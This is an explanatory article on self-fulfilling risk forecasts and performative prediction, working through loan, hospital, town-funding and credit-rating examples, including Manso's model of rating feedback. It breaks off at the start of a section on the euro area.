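# Self-fulfilling risk forecasts: how AI systems that allocate resources can cause the decline they predict

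## What a self-fulfilling risk forecast is

A self-fulfilling risk forecast is a prediction of loss or decline that comes true partly because people or institutions acted on it, when another outcome was possible. Social scientists have studied such forecasts since the 1920s. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject around 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts. Their standard example is a bank loan.

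In this invented example, a bank charges a standard interest rate to applicants whose chance of default (failing to repay) it estimates at below 10%, and a higher rate to everyone else. In one group of applicants, 8 in 100 would default at the standard rate and 15 in 100 at the higher rate, because some of them can't afford the larger monthly payment. The bank's model estimates the group's risk at 12%, so the bank charges the higher rate, and 15 in 100 default. The bank's analysts will probably conclude that 12% was too low. They raise the forecast to 15%, the bank keeps charging the higher rate, and the forecast then matches the default rate. If the model had started at 8%, the bank would have charged the standard rate, and that forecast would have matched the default rate too.

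*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), the paper that founded the machine-learning work, opens with a loan of this kind and observes that the bank's model is not calibrated to the defaults that follow from using it. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so of all the borrowers given a 12% chance of default, about 12 in 100 default. In the invented case, the model starts out uncalibrated and becomes calibrated after one revision, but the borrowers are no better off. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2022) points out that a model that predicted less risk, and so led to cheaper loans, could let some people who had looked risky repay them.

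The bank lacks a counterfactual forecast, which would predict what happens under each decision open to it, in this case 8% at the standard rate and 15% at the higher one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that conditioning the forecast on the interest rate could remove the problem in the loan case.

The loan has four parts: a forecast, an allocation, an outcome and a new forecast. The allocation is the decision about who gets a resource and on what terms, and whoever makes that decision is the allocator. An allocator can be a loan officer, an insurance company, a ministry or an AI system. (With an AI system the risk in question is still the borrower's or the town's, and not a danger from AI.)

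For these parts to form a loop, each has to affect the next. The forecast has to change the allocation. The allocation has to change the outcome, which depends on how badly the recipient needs the resource and whether anyone else will supply it. A borrower who can get the standard rate at another bank is safe from one bank's pessimistic forecast, but not if every bank uses the same model. Finally, the outcome has to reach the forecaster, which has to treat it as evidence about the borrower when it is partly evidence about the loan. The first three parts are enough for a forecast to fulfil itself once, and the fourth makes the mistake last.

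Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes that misreading part of the definition. He excludes driving on the left in Britain, since drivers understand that they each keep left because the others do. This seems too strict for finance, where an investor may know that her selling helps cause a crash and sell anyway.

### What decides the direction

Acting on a forecast can make it more or less likely to come true, depending mostly on whether resources move away from the predicted risk or toward it. Lenders and insurers move resources away. The worse the forecast, the more they charge for credit or cover, until at some point they refuse to provide it. If people were relying on that resource to avoid the predicted loss, withdrawing it makes the loss more likely, and the forecast tends to fulfil itself. Aid agencies and tutors send help where trouble looks most likely. If the help works,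 it prevents the trouble, and the forecast is self-defeating. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) lists several systems of this kind, including models that direct assistance to tenants at risk of eviction and early-warning systems for students likely to drop out.

Medical forecasts can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One estimates the chance that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge, and a high score prompts follow-up care that can prevent the readmission. The other estimates the chance of death, and a high score can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, after which the patient dies.

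The mortality model looks accurate on its record because its high-risk patients died, while the readmission model looks inaccurate because its high-risk patients stayed at home and each one counts as a false alarm. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) notes that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions and interventions influence outcomes. A hospital that chose between the two models by their records could easily keep the more harmful one.

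The rule about direction assumes that the resource does some good. Strictly, a forecast's effect depends both on whether a higher forecast brings more or less of the resource and on whether more of the resource lowers or raises the risk. Perdomo and colleagues mention crime forecasts, which send police to places where their presence may deter crime. Such a forecast would be self-defeating in the ordinary way. But Biggs describes a case where police attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back, so the resource sent to deal with the predicted trouble produces it.

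Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself therefore depends on the response to it as well as on the forecast. A school's forecast that a pupil will fail tends to defeat itself if the school finds him a tutor, and to fulfil itself if the school gives his place to someone else.

### Warnings and causes

Many gloomy forecasts come true without causing the outcome they predict. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the essay that gave the phenomenon its name, gives the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit is not altered by predictions of its return. Insurance premiums and storm forecasts likewise have no effect on a hurricane, although people who hear a forecast can board up their windows and reduce the damage.

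Biggs distinguishes a correct warning from a self-fulfilling one by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. If he would have done as well under a teacher who thought him mediocre, the belief was simply correct; otherwise, it helped cause his success. The people involved find the two cases hard to tell apart because in both the belief comes before the confirmation. They also have good reason to assume the belief was simply correct, because this is common. Talented pupils do perform well, and some banks fail because they really were insolvent.

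Many forecasts in credit and insurance are likely to be part warning and part self-fulfilling. An insurer's forecast that hurricanes will hit a coastal town is only a warning, because it cannot cause hurricanes. But a forecast that the town's finances will decline can come true both because storms destroy property and because insurers who read the storm forecast leave. If owners then cannot get cover, buyers may be unable to get mortgages, house prices fall, and the town's property-tax receipts fall with them. Suppose receipts drop by 30%, but would have dropped by only 10%, from storm damage, if the insurers had stayed. The forecast of decline was then a correct warning about a third of the fall, and the response to forecasts caused the rest.

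Merton's definition does not fit this town very well. It requires the belief to be false at the outset, as when a rumour brings down a sound bank, but the town really was in danger. Biggs loosens the requirement to "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The looser version suits risk forecasts better, because under Merton's any real danger, however small, would keep a forecast from counting as self-fulfilling.

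### Acting on a forecast and announcing it

The borrower in the first example does not need to know her score for it to affect her, because the bank uses it to set the rate she pays. This is influence through allocation. Influence through publicity, by contrast, requires people to learn of the forecast and change what they do.

Merton's parable is of this second kind. In 1932 the fictional Last National Bank is flourishing until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, and their withdrawals make it so. Each depositor is in a sense a small allocator, deciding whether to leave money with the bank. But no single depositor could have made the bank fail; it failed because the rumour and the sight of other people queuing led many to withdraw their money.

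Whether publishing a forecast makes it more or less likely to come true depends on how people respond to one another. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a public forecast of a run tends to cause one. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that if a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

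It is hard to know how voters will react to an election forecast. A published forecast of victory may make the favourite's supporters complacent, motivate the other side, or do neither. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, concludes that nobody can observe the direction of the effect beforehand. When a forecast is used to allocate resources, its influence is usually easier to work out, because the allocator tends to have a rule, such as charging more when the forecast risk is above 10%, that an outsider could in principle read.

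Forecasters have long worried that publishing a forecast could help bring it about. The economist James Tobin told a story he had heard from W. L. Crum of the Harvard Economic Service, which sold business forecasts by subscription. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant there noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no cause for one and suppressed the report, fearing that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service would itself hurt the markets. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) re-examined the data and found only mild support for the story. The service's index of speculation did fall by more than 10% between March and June 1929, but two other stock indices from the period show no such drop. The service had also been openly pessimistic that spring, telling subscribers in May that the signs of recession "continue to pile up".

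Even if the story is true, silence like Crum's blocks only one of the ways a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. A bank that keeps its scores secret still uses them to set interest rates.

### Merton, Morgenstern and the replies of 1954

Merton cared more about race than about banks. He described white Americans who believed Black Americans were inferior, made sure school money was not "wasted" on them, and then cited the small number of Black graduates as proof. He noted that Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil. This example has all four parts of the loop, with school funds as the resource. Merton called the result a "reign of error" because the prophet can point to the actual course of events as evidence that he was right from the start.

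Biggs doubts that this example qualifies. Perhaps whites used the belief in inferiority to rationalise hatred and fear, and would have withheld the money whatever they thought about intelligence. In that case the belief did not cause the outcome, and correcting it would have changed nothing. The objection is good, and it applies wherever an allocator may have reasons other than the forecast for withholding resources.

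Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that destroys itself, only in a footnote. Twenty years earlier, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern had considered it the normal fate of economic forecasts. In a 1928 book attacking the Harvard service in Tobin's story, he wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (as translated in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess the other's next move, but each guess changes that move, so the reactions and counter-reactions never end.

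Two papers published in 1954 showed that the chain can end. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections. The election case is easier to follow. Suppose a pollster knows that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that some voters desert a front-runner, so each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50 lowers her share by half a point. If he publishes 60, she gets 55. If he corrects himself and publishes 55, she gets 57.5. So far, each forecast changes the result it predicts, as with Holmes and Moriarty. But if he publishes 56⅔, she gets exactly 56⅔, because that figure already includes the forecast's effect on voters.

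The general argument does not depend on such convenient numbers. Suppose a square graph has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100. A curve shows the outcome that each possible forecast would bring about, and the diagonal from bottom left to top right marks the forecasts that come true. The curve must start on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and finish on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point (a fixed point) is correct after publication. Grunberg and Modigliani had publicly announced forecasts in mind and treated private ones as having no effect. But the same diagram applies to a bank's confidential score, because the score affects the outcome through what the bank charges.

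Without the condition about breaks, there may be no single number that comes true. For example, suppose a relief agency sends food to every district where it puts the chance of famine at 50% or more, and in one district that chance is 70% without the food and 20% with it. Any forecast of 50% or more brings food and lowers the chance to 20%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 70%, so no single number is correct. A counterfactual forecast that gave both chances, 70% without food and 20% with it, would be correct.

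Even if a correct forecast exists, forecasters may never be able to find it, because, as Palacio-Vera points out, they would have to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, added that in economies under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later put the original result modestly, writing that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction there is "conceptually at least one" correct forecast.

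If a forecast tends to defeat itself, finding a version that stays accurate after people act on it would be good news. The trouble with a self-fulfilling forecast is that there may be more than one such version. The bank in the first example had two, default rates of 8% and 15%. Either would have passed any accuracy check, but seven more borrowers in every hundred default under the second.

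## How a forecast and an allocation feed each other

The bank in the loan example had two forecasts that would come true, the pollster had one, and the relief agency had none. The number of such forecasts depends on the shape of the response curve, which links each forecast to the outcome it brings about.

### The response curve

Suppose one lender finances a town, and each year it forecasts the chance that the town will go into serious decline. It is willing to lend $200 million, minus $2 million for each percentage point of risk it forecasts. If p is the forecast, the allocation a(p) is $180 million when p is 10% and $100 million when p is 50%.

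The town spends the money on its roads, schools and payroll. With the full $200 million it has a 5% chance of serious decline, and every missing million adds a quarter of a point. Putting the two steps together gives the true probability as a function of the forecast:

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p

If the forecast is 50%, the lender holds back $100 million and the town has a 30% chance of decline, so the forecast was much too high. If the forecast is zero, the town gets all the money and still has a 5% chance of decline, so the forecast was too low. The fixed point, where f(p) = p, is 10%. At that forecast, the lender holds back $20 million, which raises the chance of decline from 5% to 10%.

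So this lender's only accurate forecast is one that doubles the town's risk. If the lender had ignored its forecast and lent the full amount, the risk would have been 5%.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a curve of the same form, in which the true probability is a weighted average of the forecast and an initial probability. Equal weights and an initial probability of 10% give the town's curve. This form makes 10% look like the risk the town would face without a forecast, but half of that risk comes from the lender's caution.

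### Feedback strength

The 0.5 in the formula is the feedback strength, or how far the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. The lender lends $2 million less for each additional point of forecast risk, and each missing million adds a quarter of a point to the town's true risk. Multiplying these two slopes gives half a point of true risk for each point of forecast risk.

The feedback strength is the product of the two slopes, so there is no loop if either is zero. A lender bound by a long contract can make inaccurate forecasts without hurting the town. If other lenders replaced half of any money the lender withheld, the town's dependence would halve, and the feedback strength would fall to 0.25. The feedback strength is negative for an aid agency that sends more money as its forecast worsens.

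Economists can measure how much borrowers depend on a particular lender. Nguyen (2019), in *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, studied bank branches that closed because of mergers, since local decline is less likely to have caused those closures. Small-business lending nearby fell by $453,000 a year from a base of $4.7 million and stayed down for up to six years, so other lenders evidently did not make up the difference.

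Other lenders may eventually fill the gap. The four largest American banks cut their small-business lending sharply in 2008, and Chen, Hanson and Stein, in *The Decline of Big Bank Lending to Small Business*, compared counties by those banks' share of the local market. Where that share was large, fewer businesses expanded, unemployment rose and wages fell. After 2010 other lenders slowly replaced the lost lending, though at higher interest rates, and unemployment was back to normal by 2014. The town's quarter of a point per million is therefore a simplification, since losing a lender probably hurts a town most just after the lender leaves.

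Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured the effect of a credit score on default. They used a credit-scoring rule that counts several loan inquiries as one if they fall within 14 days. A borrower whose inquiries straddle the cut-off loses about five points, although nothing else in her credit report has changed. The extra counted inquiry raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their records, but had no effect among people with clean records. Lenders may react more sharply to a lower score when the borrower already has negative marks, or such borrowers may have fewer alternatives. Either would raise the feedback strength.

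### When the response is gradual

Suppose the lender finances a hundred towns like the one above and starts by wrongly forecasting a 50% chance of decline for each. Each year after that, it sets its forecast to the share of towns that declined the year before, which is a crude form of retraining. To keep the arithmetic simple, every town starts afresh each year.

| Year | Forecast | Credit held back per town | Towns that decline, on average |
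|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $100 million | 30 |
| 2 | 30% | $60 million | 20 |
| 3 | 20% | $40 million | 15 |
| 4 | 15% | $30 million | 12.5 |

The forecast starts 40 points above the fixed point, and the error halves every year. In the first year, 20 more towns decline than would have at the fixed point, then 10, then 5, for an eventual total of 40. The lender's analysts would probably still be pleased with their progress, because the error keeps shrinking. If the feedback strength were 0.9 and the fixed point still 10%, the error would shrink by only a tenth each year, and the same initial error would cause 360 extra declines.

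Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the general theorem, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Under certain conditions on how the model's errors are measured, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the population's response is weak enough. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most a constant factor. When the forecast is a single number, as here, that factor is the feedback strength, which must be below 1.

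A lasting change in the town's circumstances has a different effect from a mistaken forecast. Suppose a factory closes for good, and the risk with full credit rises from 5% to 10%. The lender responds to the extra five points by raising its forecast, which adds 2.5 points to the risk. Its reaction to those adds another 1.25, and the increases keep halving as the risk approaches a new fixed point of 20%. The five-point shock therefore raises the risk by ten points in total.

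In general, the feedback multiplies a lasting shock by 1/(1 − s), where s is the feedback strength. The multiplier is 2 when s is 0.5 and 10 when s is 0.9, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1. Climate scientists use the same formula for warming that causes more warming. A textbook chapter on LibreTexts derives it, and there too the feedback factor is the product of two responses. In the town, a lender can correct its own errors quite quickly and still double the harm from every real, lasting shock.

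Response curves can be nonlinear. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Their curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Its slope is 0.4 at the 10% point and 0.64 at the 90% point, so small errors near either one fade.

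At 60% the slope is about 1.2, so small errors grow. A forecast of 65% produces a 66% chance of a run, and if the newspaper keeps updating, its forecast climbs towards 90%. If it starts at 55%, the chance is 54% and the forecast falls towards 10%. A forecast of exactly 60% would come true, but the newspaper would be unlikely to stay there. A curve can have several fixed points only if it is steep somewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is only one if changing the forecast by a point always changes the true probability by at most some constant fraction of a point.

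### When the response is abrupt

Many allocators use a trigger, a rule that changes the allocation abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose another town has a 10% chance of serious decline with a yearly grant and a 30% chance without it, and the ministry pays the grant only if the forecast is below 20%.

The response curve is now flat at 10% for every forecast below 20% and flat at 30% for every forecast of 20% or more, so a forecast of 10% or 30% would each prove exactly right. The economist Gustavo Manso's model of credit ratings can have more than one self-confirming outcome for a similar reason.

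When a forecast is near the cutoff for a grant, a small error can change the town's chance of decline. If the first forecast is 19%, the town gets its grant and has a 10% chance of decline, so the forecaster later revises the figure down to 10%. If the first forecast is 21%, the town loses its grant and has a 30% chance of decline, so the forecaster revises the figure up to 30%. The two first forecasts differ by only two points, but whichever one is used, the forecaster will later have evidence that it should have been further from the cutoff.

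Forecasts could easily fall near the line. Suppose the forecaster has records for a hundred similar towns, half of which received the grant, but the records don't show which ones did. About 10% of the towns with the grant declined, and about 30% of those without it, so the best estimate from the pooled records is about 20%, with a standard error of roughly four points. The ministry is then about as likely to pay the grant as to withhold it.

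Testing the forecast's influence with small changes would be misleading here. Moving the forecast from 10% to 12%, or from 30% to 28%, doesn't change the true risk, so the measured feedback strength is zero at both fixed points. But moving it from 19% to 20% raises the true risk by 20 points.

The forecaster's own record can't show whether its forecasts influenced outcomes either, because if it predicts 30% for every such town, none gets a grant and there is no funded town to compare the others with. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters who are allowed to randomise can always achieve calibration, however their forecasts influence outcomes. But calibrated forecasts can still be close to the worst available. Perdomo observes that someone who looked only at the data might conclude that the forecast was very good and had no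 influence.

If the response is self-defeating, a trigger can prevent the forecast from settling. The relief agency would keep revising its famine forecast from 70% to 20% and back as food aid started and stopped. Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a minimal example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, where the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They argue that abrupt changes in outcomes at a threshold are common in practice, and cite Wisconsin public schools, where the graduation rate jumps at the predicted probability below which students receive extra help.

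In Peru, if a bank holding at least 20% of a person's debt gave them a bad risk rating, the rules required their other banks to adopt it. Some people owed money in both Peruvian soles and US dollars, so a shift in the exchange rate could push a bad loan from 19% of their debt to 21%. *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) compares borrowers just above the 20% threshold with otherwise very similar borrowers just below it. Those above it had worse ratings for about five months, although the change in the exchange rate was not evidence about whether they would repay.

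### Why restoring the forecast may not restore the town

Garmaise and Natividad found that the Peruvian ratings recovered, with no difference between the two groups' ratings by the second year. Loan balances were unaffected in the first year, but among borrowers who still had banks, the unlucky ones' balances were more than 30% lower by the second year and more than 35% lower by the third. The unlucky borrowers were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to have left the consumer loan market by the third year, compared with an overall rate of 15%. The most likely explanation is that banks could see each borrower's past ratings, so the bad rating kept affecting lending after it had officially ended.

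A trigger can make a temporary setback last even if nobody keeps such a record. Suppose the town with the grant has a bad year that adds 11 points to its risk of decline. Its risk is now 21% with the grant, the forecast rises to match, and the ministry stops paying. Without the grant, the risk jumps to 41%. When the bad year passes, the extra 11 points disappear, but the town still has no grant. Its actual and forecast risk are therefore both 30%, and the ministry still won't pay.

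The town lost its grant when its risk with the grant rose above 20%. To regain the grant under the same rule, the town must bring its risk without the grant below 20%, which means becoming at least ten points safer than it was before the trouble started. Ecologists call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) describes it as a central challenge for restoring damaged ecosystems.

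So far the town itself has not changed, so the ministry could repair the damage by overriding the forecast once. The grant would return, the risk would fall to 10%, and a forecast of 10% would then sustain itself. But suppose that after several years without the grant, the town has closed its secondary school and lost many of its younger families, and its risk is now 25% with the grant and 45% without it. If the ministry restores the old forecast of 10%, the grant returns, but the risk turns out to be 25%. The forecaster then raises the forecast to 25%, which is above the cutoff for the grant, and the grant stops again. Because a forecast of 10% no longer sustains itself, the ministry would have to keep paying the grant despite an accurate forecast for long enough to rebuild what the town had lost.

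Detroit shows how hard such losses are to reverse. *Rethinking Detroit* (Owens, Rossi-Hansberg and Sarte, 2017) asks why a ring of largely vacant neighbourhoods surrounds a busy downtown, when people who work downtown could shorten their commutes by living there. It argues that nobody wants to be the only resident of a neighbourhood, and no single developer will build enough homes to attract the first residents. A neighbourhood can therefore stay empty even though it would thrive if enough people moved in together.

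One history of Detroit describes how falling home values cut tax revenue, while the cost of serving half-empty streets did not fall as much. Owners abandoned houses, and the city has demolished well over 100,000 homes since the 1980s. Detroit's decline began when car makers moved their plants elsewhere, so it is poor evidence that forecasts cause decline. It is better evidence that decline can be hard to reverse, since a more optimistic forecast would not by itself replace the lost houses.

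### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that each forecast has its full effect before the forecaster makes the next one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* contrasts traffic, which adjusts to new route predictions within hours, with loan applicants, who may take years to adapt to a new scoring model. A forecaster who checks too early could miss the feedback. In Peru, a check after one year would have found no fall in borrowing. Researchers have built versions of the model in which the outcome also depends on the previous state of the population, and these could represent the closed school.

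It also treats each town as separate. With a fixed budget, money withheld from one town may go to another, in which case the region is harmed less than the first town. But when a town declines, its neighbours can also lose customers and jobs. How far such effects reach depends on the resource. Nguyen found that the effect of a bank branch closing faded out within six miles.

Several allocators can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose two lenders finance the same town, each with a feedback strength of 0.6. If both forecasts are 10 points too high, each adds 6 points to the true risk, so next year's forecasts are 12 points too high, and the error keeps growing until the lenders have no more credit to withdraw. A lender that tested only its own influence would measure a feedback strength of 0.6 and expect its errors to fade.

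In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) analyze the general case using a table of how strongly each forecaster's model affects every other's. The outcome depends on the table's spectral radius, the factor by which the network can keep multiplying a disturbance in the long run. If it is below 1, repeated retraining settles on a single equilibrium. Above 1, some networks may still settle, but the paper constructs others in which forecasters with only local information keep making harmful errors. The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. In a ring where each forecaster affects only the next one, with a strength of 0.9, errors fade however many forecasters there are.

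Finally, the towns in these examples only receive money or go without it, whereas real recipients react. Among Peruvian borrowers who already had a loan in the courts, those pushed over the threshold were 12 percentage points more likely to pay off such a loan within a year. This kind of response should make a pessimistic forecast less likely to come true. Other applicants may change what the model measures without becoming safer, for instance by rearranging their payments to improve their score. And residents who hear that their town is likely to decline may sell their property and leave while the lender is still funding the town in full.

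## Credit ratings in debt crises

A credit rating is a forecast that one company publishes and thousands of others use to allocate money. Three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. They grade firms, banks and governments from AAA, for the safest borrowers, down to D, for those in default. Each step on the scale is called a notch. Lenders and regulators have written ratings into contracts and rules, so a single downgrade can lead many separate allocators to treat a borrower differently, even though the agencies themselves don't lend.

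During the euro area's debt crisis, which was at its worst from 2010 to 2012, many European politicians believed that credit rating agencies were causing the defaults they warned of. Economic theory shows how this could happen even if the agencies were trying only to be accurate. It is harder to establish whether it did happen, because a government in trouble tends to get both a bad rating and a high interest rate, even if the rating has no effect on the rate.

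### How a downgrade turns into a cost

A downgrade affects a borrower most directly through a rating trigger, a clause in a loan contract that raises the interest rate or lets the lender demand early repayment when the borrower's rating falls below a stated grade. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported triggers in their financial contracts.

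After a downgrade, a borrower without rating triggers pays higher interest as it refinances its debt. Suppose a government owes €300 billion and a downgrade adds two percentage points to the rate on new borrowing. If a tenth of the debt falls due each year, the extra annual interest is €600 million in the first year and reaches €6 billion in the tenth. If half falls due each year, it is €3 billion in the first year. *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields* (El-Shagi and von Schweinitz, 2016) points out that higher rates therefore have to last a long time to do much damage, unless the debt is very short-term. Such debt is mostly found in countries whose ratings were low to begin with.

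Rules tied to credit ratings add to the pressure. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and many regulations restrict or penalise institutions that hold anything lower. The European Central Bank (ECB), which lends to banks against collateral, lent less against government bonds with lower ratings and refused the worst-rated ones.

The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that rating agencies mainly sell "regulatory licenses". In his view, a good rating is valuable because it satisfies the rules, whether or not it tells investors anything (described in Aizenman, Binici and Hutchison, 2013, *Credit Ratings and the Pricing of Sovereign Debt during the Euro Crisis*). If he is right, a fund manager may have to sell a bond after a downgrade even if she thinks the downgrade is mistaken.

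Some evidence for this comes from a 2005 rule change that involved no new information about any borrower. The investment bank Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which the agencies disagreed, which moved some bonds from high-yield to investment grade. Manso cites a study which found that these bonds earned unusually high returns after the announcement.

A government's downgrade also spreads to other borrowers, because agencies seldom rate a firm or bank above its government. Economists call this limit the sovereign ceiling. The resulting downgrades can raise firms' borrowing costs, slow the economy and reduce the tax revenue the government uses to repay its debts.

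### Manso's model

Manso's model has one firm and one rating agency, and the agency's only aim is to be accurate. The firm's earnings fluctuate, and the interest on its debt rises as its rating falls. The owners keep paying as long as keeping the firm is worth more to them than giving it up, so they default when earnings fall to a certain threshold. The agency bases its rating on the probability that earnings will reach that threshold within a given period.

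Suppose the agency becomes stricter and demands higher earnings for each grade. The firm then gets a lower rating for the same earnings, so it pays more interest, and the owners raise the floor, the earnings level at which they give up. A higher floor is closer to the firm's current earnings, which makes default more likely, so an accurate agency has to be stricter still.

Because each side's reaction pushes the other in the same direction, Manso proves that there is at least one pair of rating and default policies that fit each other. If several pairs fit, he calls the most lenient one the soft equilibrium and the strictest one the tough equilibrium. Both are fixed points of the kind described in the previous section. To find the soft equilibrium, he starts from the best possible ratings and lets the two sides respond in turn until neither changes. Starting from the worst possible ratings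 leads to the tough equilibrium.

In his base case, the firm earns 1 unit a year on average, and the agency gives it the better of two grades if its chance of default is below 20%. After tax, interest costs 0.75 a year with the better grade and 1.3 with the worse. In an average year, the owners of a well-rated firm have 0.25 left over, while the owners of a badly rated one have to put in 0.3 of their own money and so have far less reason to keep the firm going through a bad year.

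Bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the firm's assets in this example. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of the firm's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

The agency's record would look equally good in both equilibria, as with the bank's two loan forecasts. Manso still ranks the soft equilibrium as best for everyone because it has the fewest bankruptcies. Bankruptcy costs are the only waste in his model, so fewer bankruptcies leave more for owners and lenders to share.

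The loop can also produce a single outcome. If the firm pays the same interest whatever its rating, the agency only observes the firm, and there is one equilibrium. There is also only one if earnings follow a standard random process with no tendency to return to an average, even when interest depends on the rating. The base case has three equilibria (the soft, the tough and one in between) because of the numbers Manso chose and his assumption that earnings tend to return to a long-run average. Several empirical studies have found this tendency in company earnings.

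Manso also takes the firm's earnings as given. He concedes that the tough equilibrium might sometimes be better if owners could change earnings through their investment decisions. One can imagine, for example, a strict agency discouraging reckless projects.

### The credit cliff

A small shock can make a borrower's rating fall several notches. The table shows an invented firm whose interest rate rises at each downgrade.

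| Rating | Default risk the rating stands for | Firm's default risk with that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Below 5% | 4.5% |
| Second | 5% to 10% | 10.5% |
| Third | 10% to 20% | 21% |
| Bottom | Above 20% | 30% |

Either the top or the bottom rating would be accurate for this firm if the agency assigned it. Suppose a rise in raw-material prices adds one percentage point to the firm's risk at every rating. The risk at the top rating is now 5.5%, so the agency lowers the firm to the second rating. The firm's interest rate then rises, which increases its risk to 11.5%, and the agency lowers it to the third rating. At that rating the risk is 22%, and the firm ends up at the bottom rating with a risk of 31%.

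Each of these downgrades was correct when the agency made it, but together they turned a one-point shock into a rise of 26.5 points. An agency that foresaw the whole sequence would cut the rating by three grades at once. In Manso's model, too, a small shock can remove the soft equilibrium, and in some cases the tough equilibrium that remains means immediate default.

S&P called this a "credit-cliff dynamic" in a report of December 2001, days after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose contracts contained several rating triggers. S&P explained there why it usually ignored triggers when it set a rating: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso replies that ignoring them makes ratings inaccurate, because a firm with triggers will default sooner than an otherwise identical firm without them. In 2004, S&P republished the report with a correction accepting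 that ratings could reflect this vulnerability.

Moody's announced in July 2002 that it would run stress tests to check whether a firm could survive if its triggers went off. Manso argues that failing such a test does not by itself justify a downgrade. If the firm in the table would go bankrupt immediately with the bottom rating, it would fail the test. But before the shock, its risk with the top rating was 4.5%, so the top rating was still accurate. The test assumes the downgrade has already happened, so it shows only what the tough equilibrium would be like.

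This argument is strongest if the agency can choose the equilibrium. If public pressure or a rival might force the tough equilibrium, the firm is riskier than its top rating implies, and an honest forecaster should take that into account. But downgrading the firm for this reason could start its decline. A later section discusses Manso's remedy, which is to give the agency a small financial stake in the borrower's survival.

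### Why competition can favour the worse outcome

During the euro crisis, European politicians debated whether to create a large European rating agency to compete with the three existing ones. In Manso's model, the effect of more competition depends on which rating the loan contracts use when agencies disagree.

Suppose two agencies rate the firm in the table before the shock, and each wants to be more accurate than the other. Both give it the top rating, and its contracts set interest by the lower rating. If one agency switches to the bottom rating, the firm has to pay the highest interest rate and its risk jumps to 30%. The bottom rating is then correct, so the agency that switched is more accurate than its rival.

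Neither agency can gain by switching in the other direction. If both give the bottom rating and one moves to the top, the contracts still use the lower rating, so the risk stays at 30% and the higher rating is wrong. Only the tough equilibrium lasts, because either agency can gain by abandoning the soft one.

If contracts instead use the higher rating, only the soft equilibrium lasts. An agency that is alone in its optimism lowers the firm's interest payments and so makes its own forecast come true, while a lone pessimist has no effect and looks mistaken.

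Loan contracts with rating triggers commonly use either the highest or the lowest of a firm's ratings. In a check of 50 randomly chosen contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. When a firm refinances in the market, its interest rate is likely to depend on both ratings. Manso shows that if either agency alone could then push the firm into immediate default, only the tough equilibrium remains.

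The result depends on the agencies responding only to the firm's current earnings. Manso notes that agencies could sustain any of the equilibria if they were patient enough and also took account of each other's past behaviour. This exception could matter a good deal, because there are only three large agencies and they have watched one another for decades.

### What happened in the euro area

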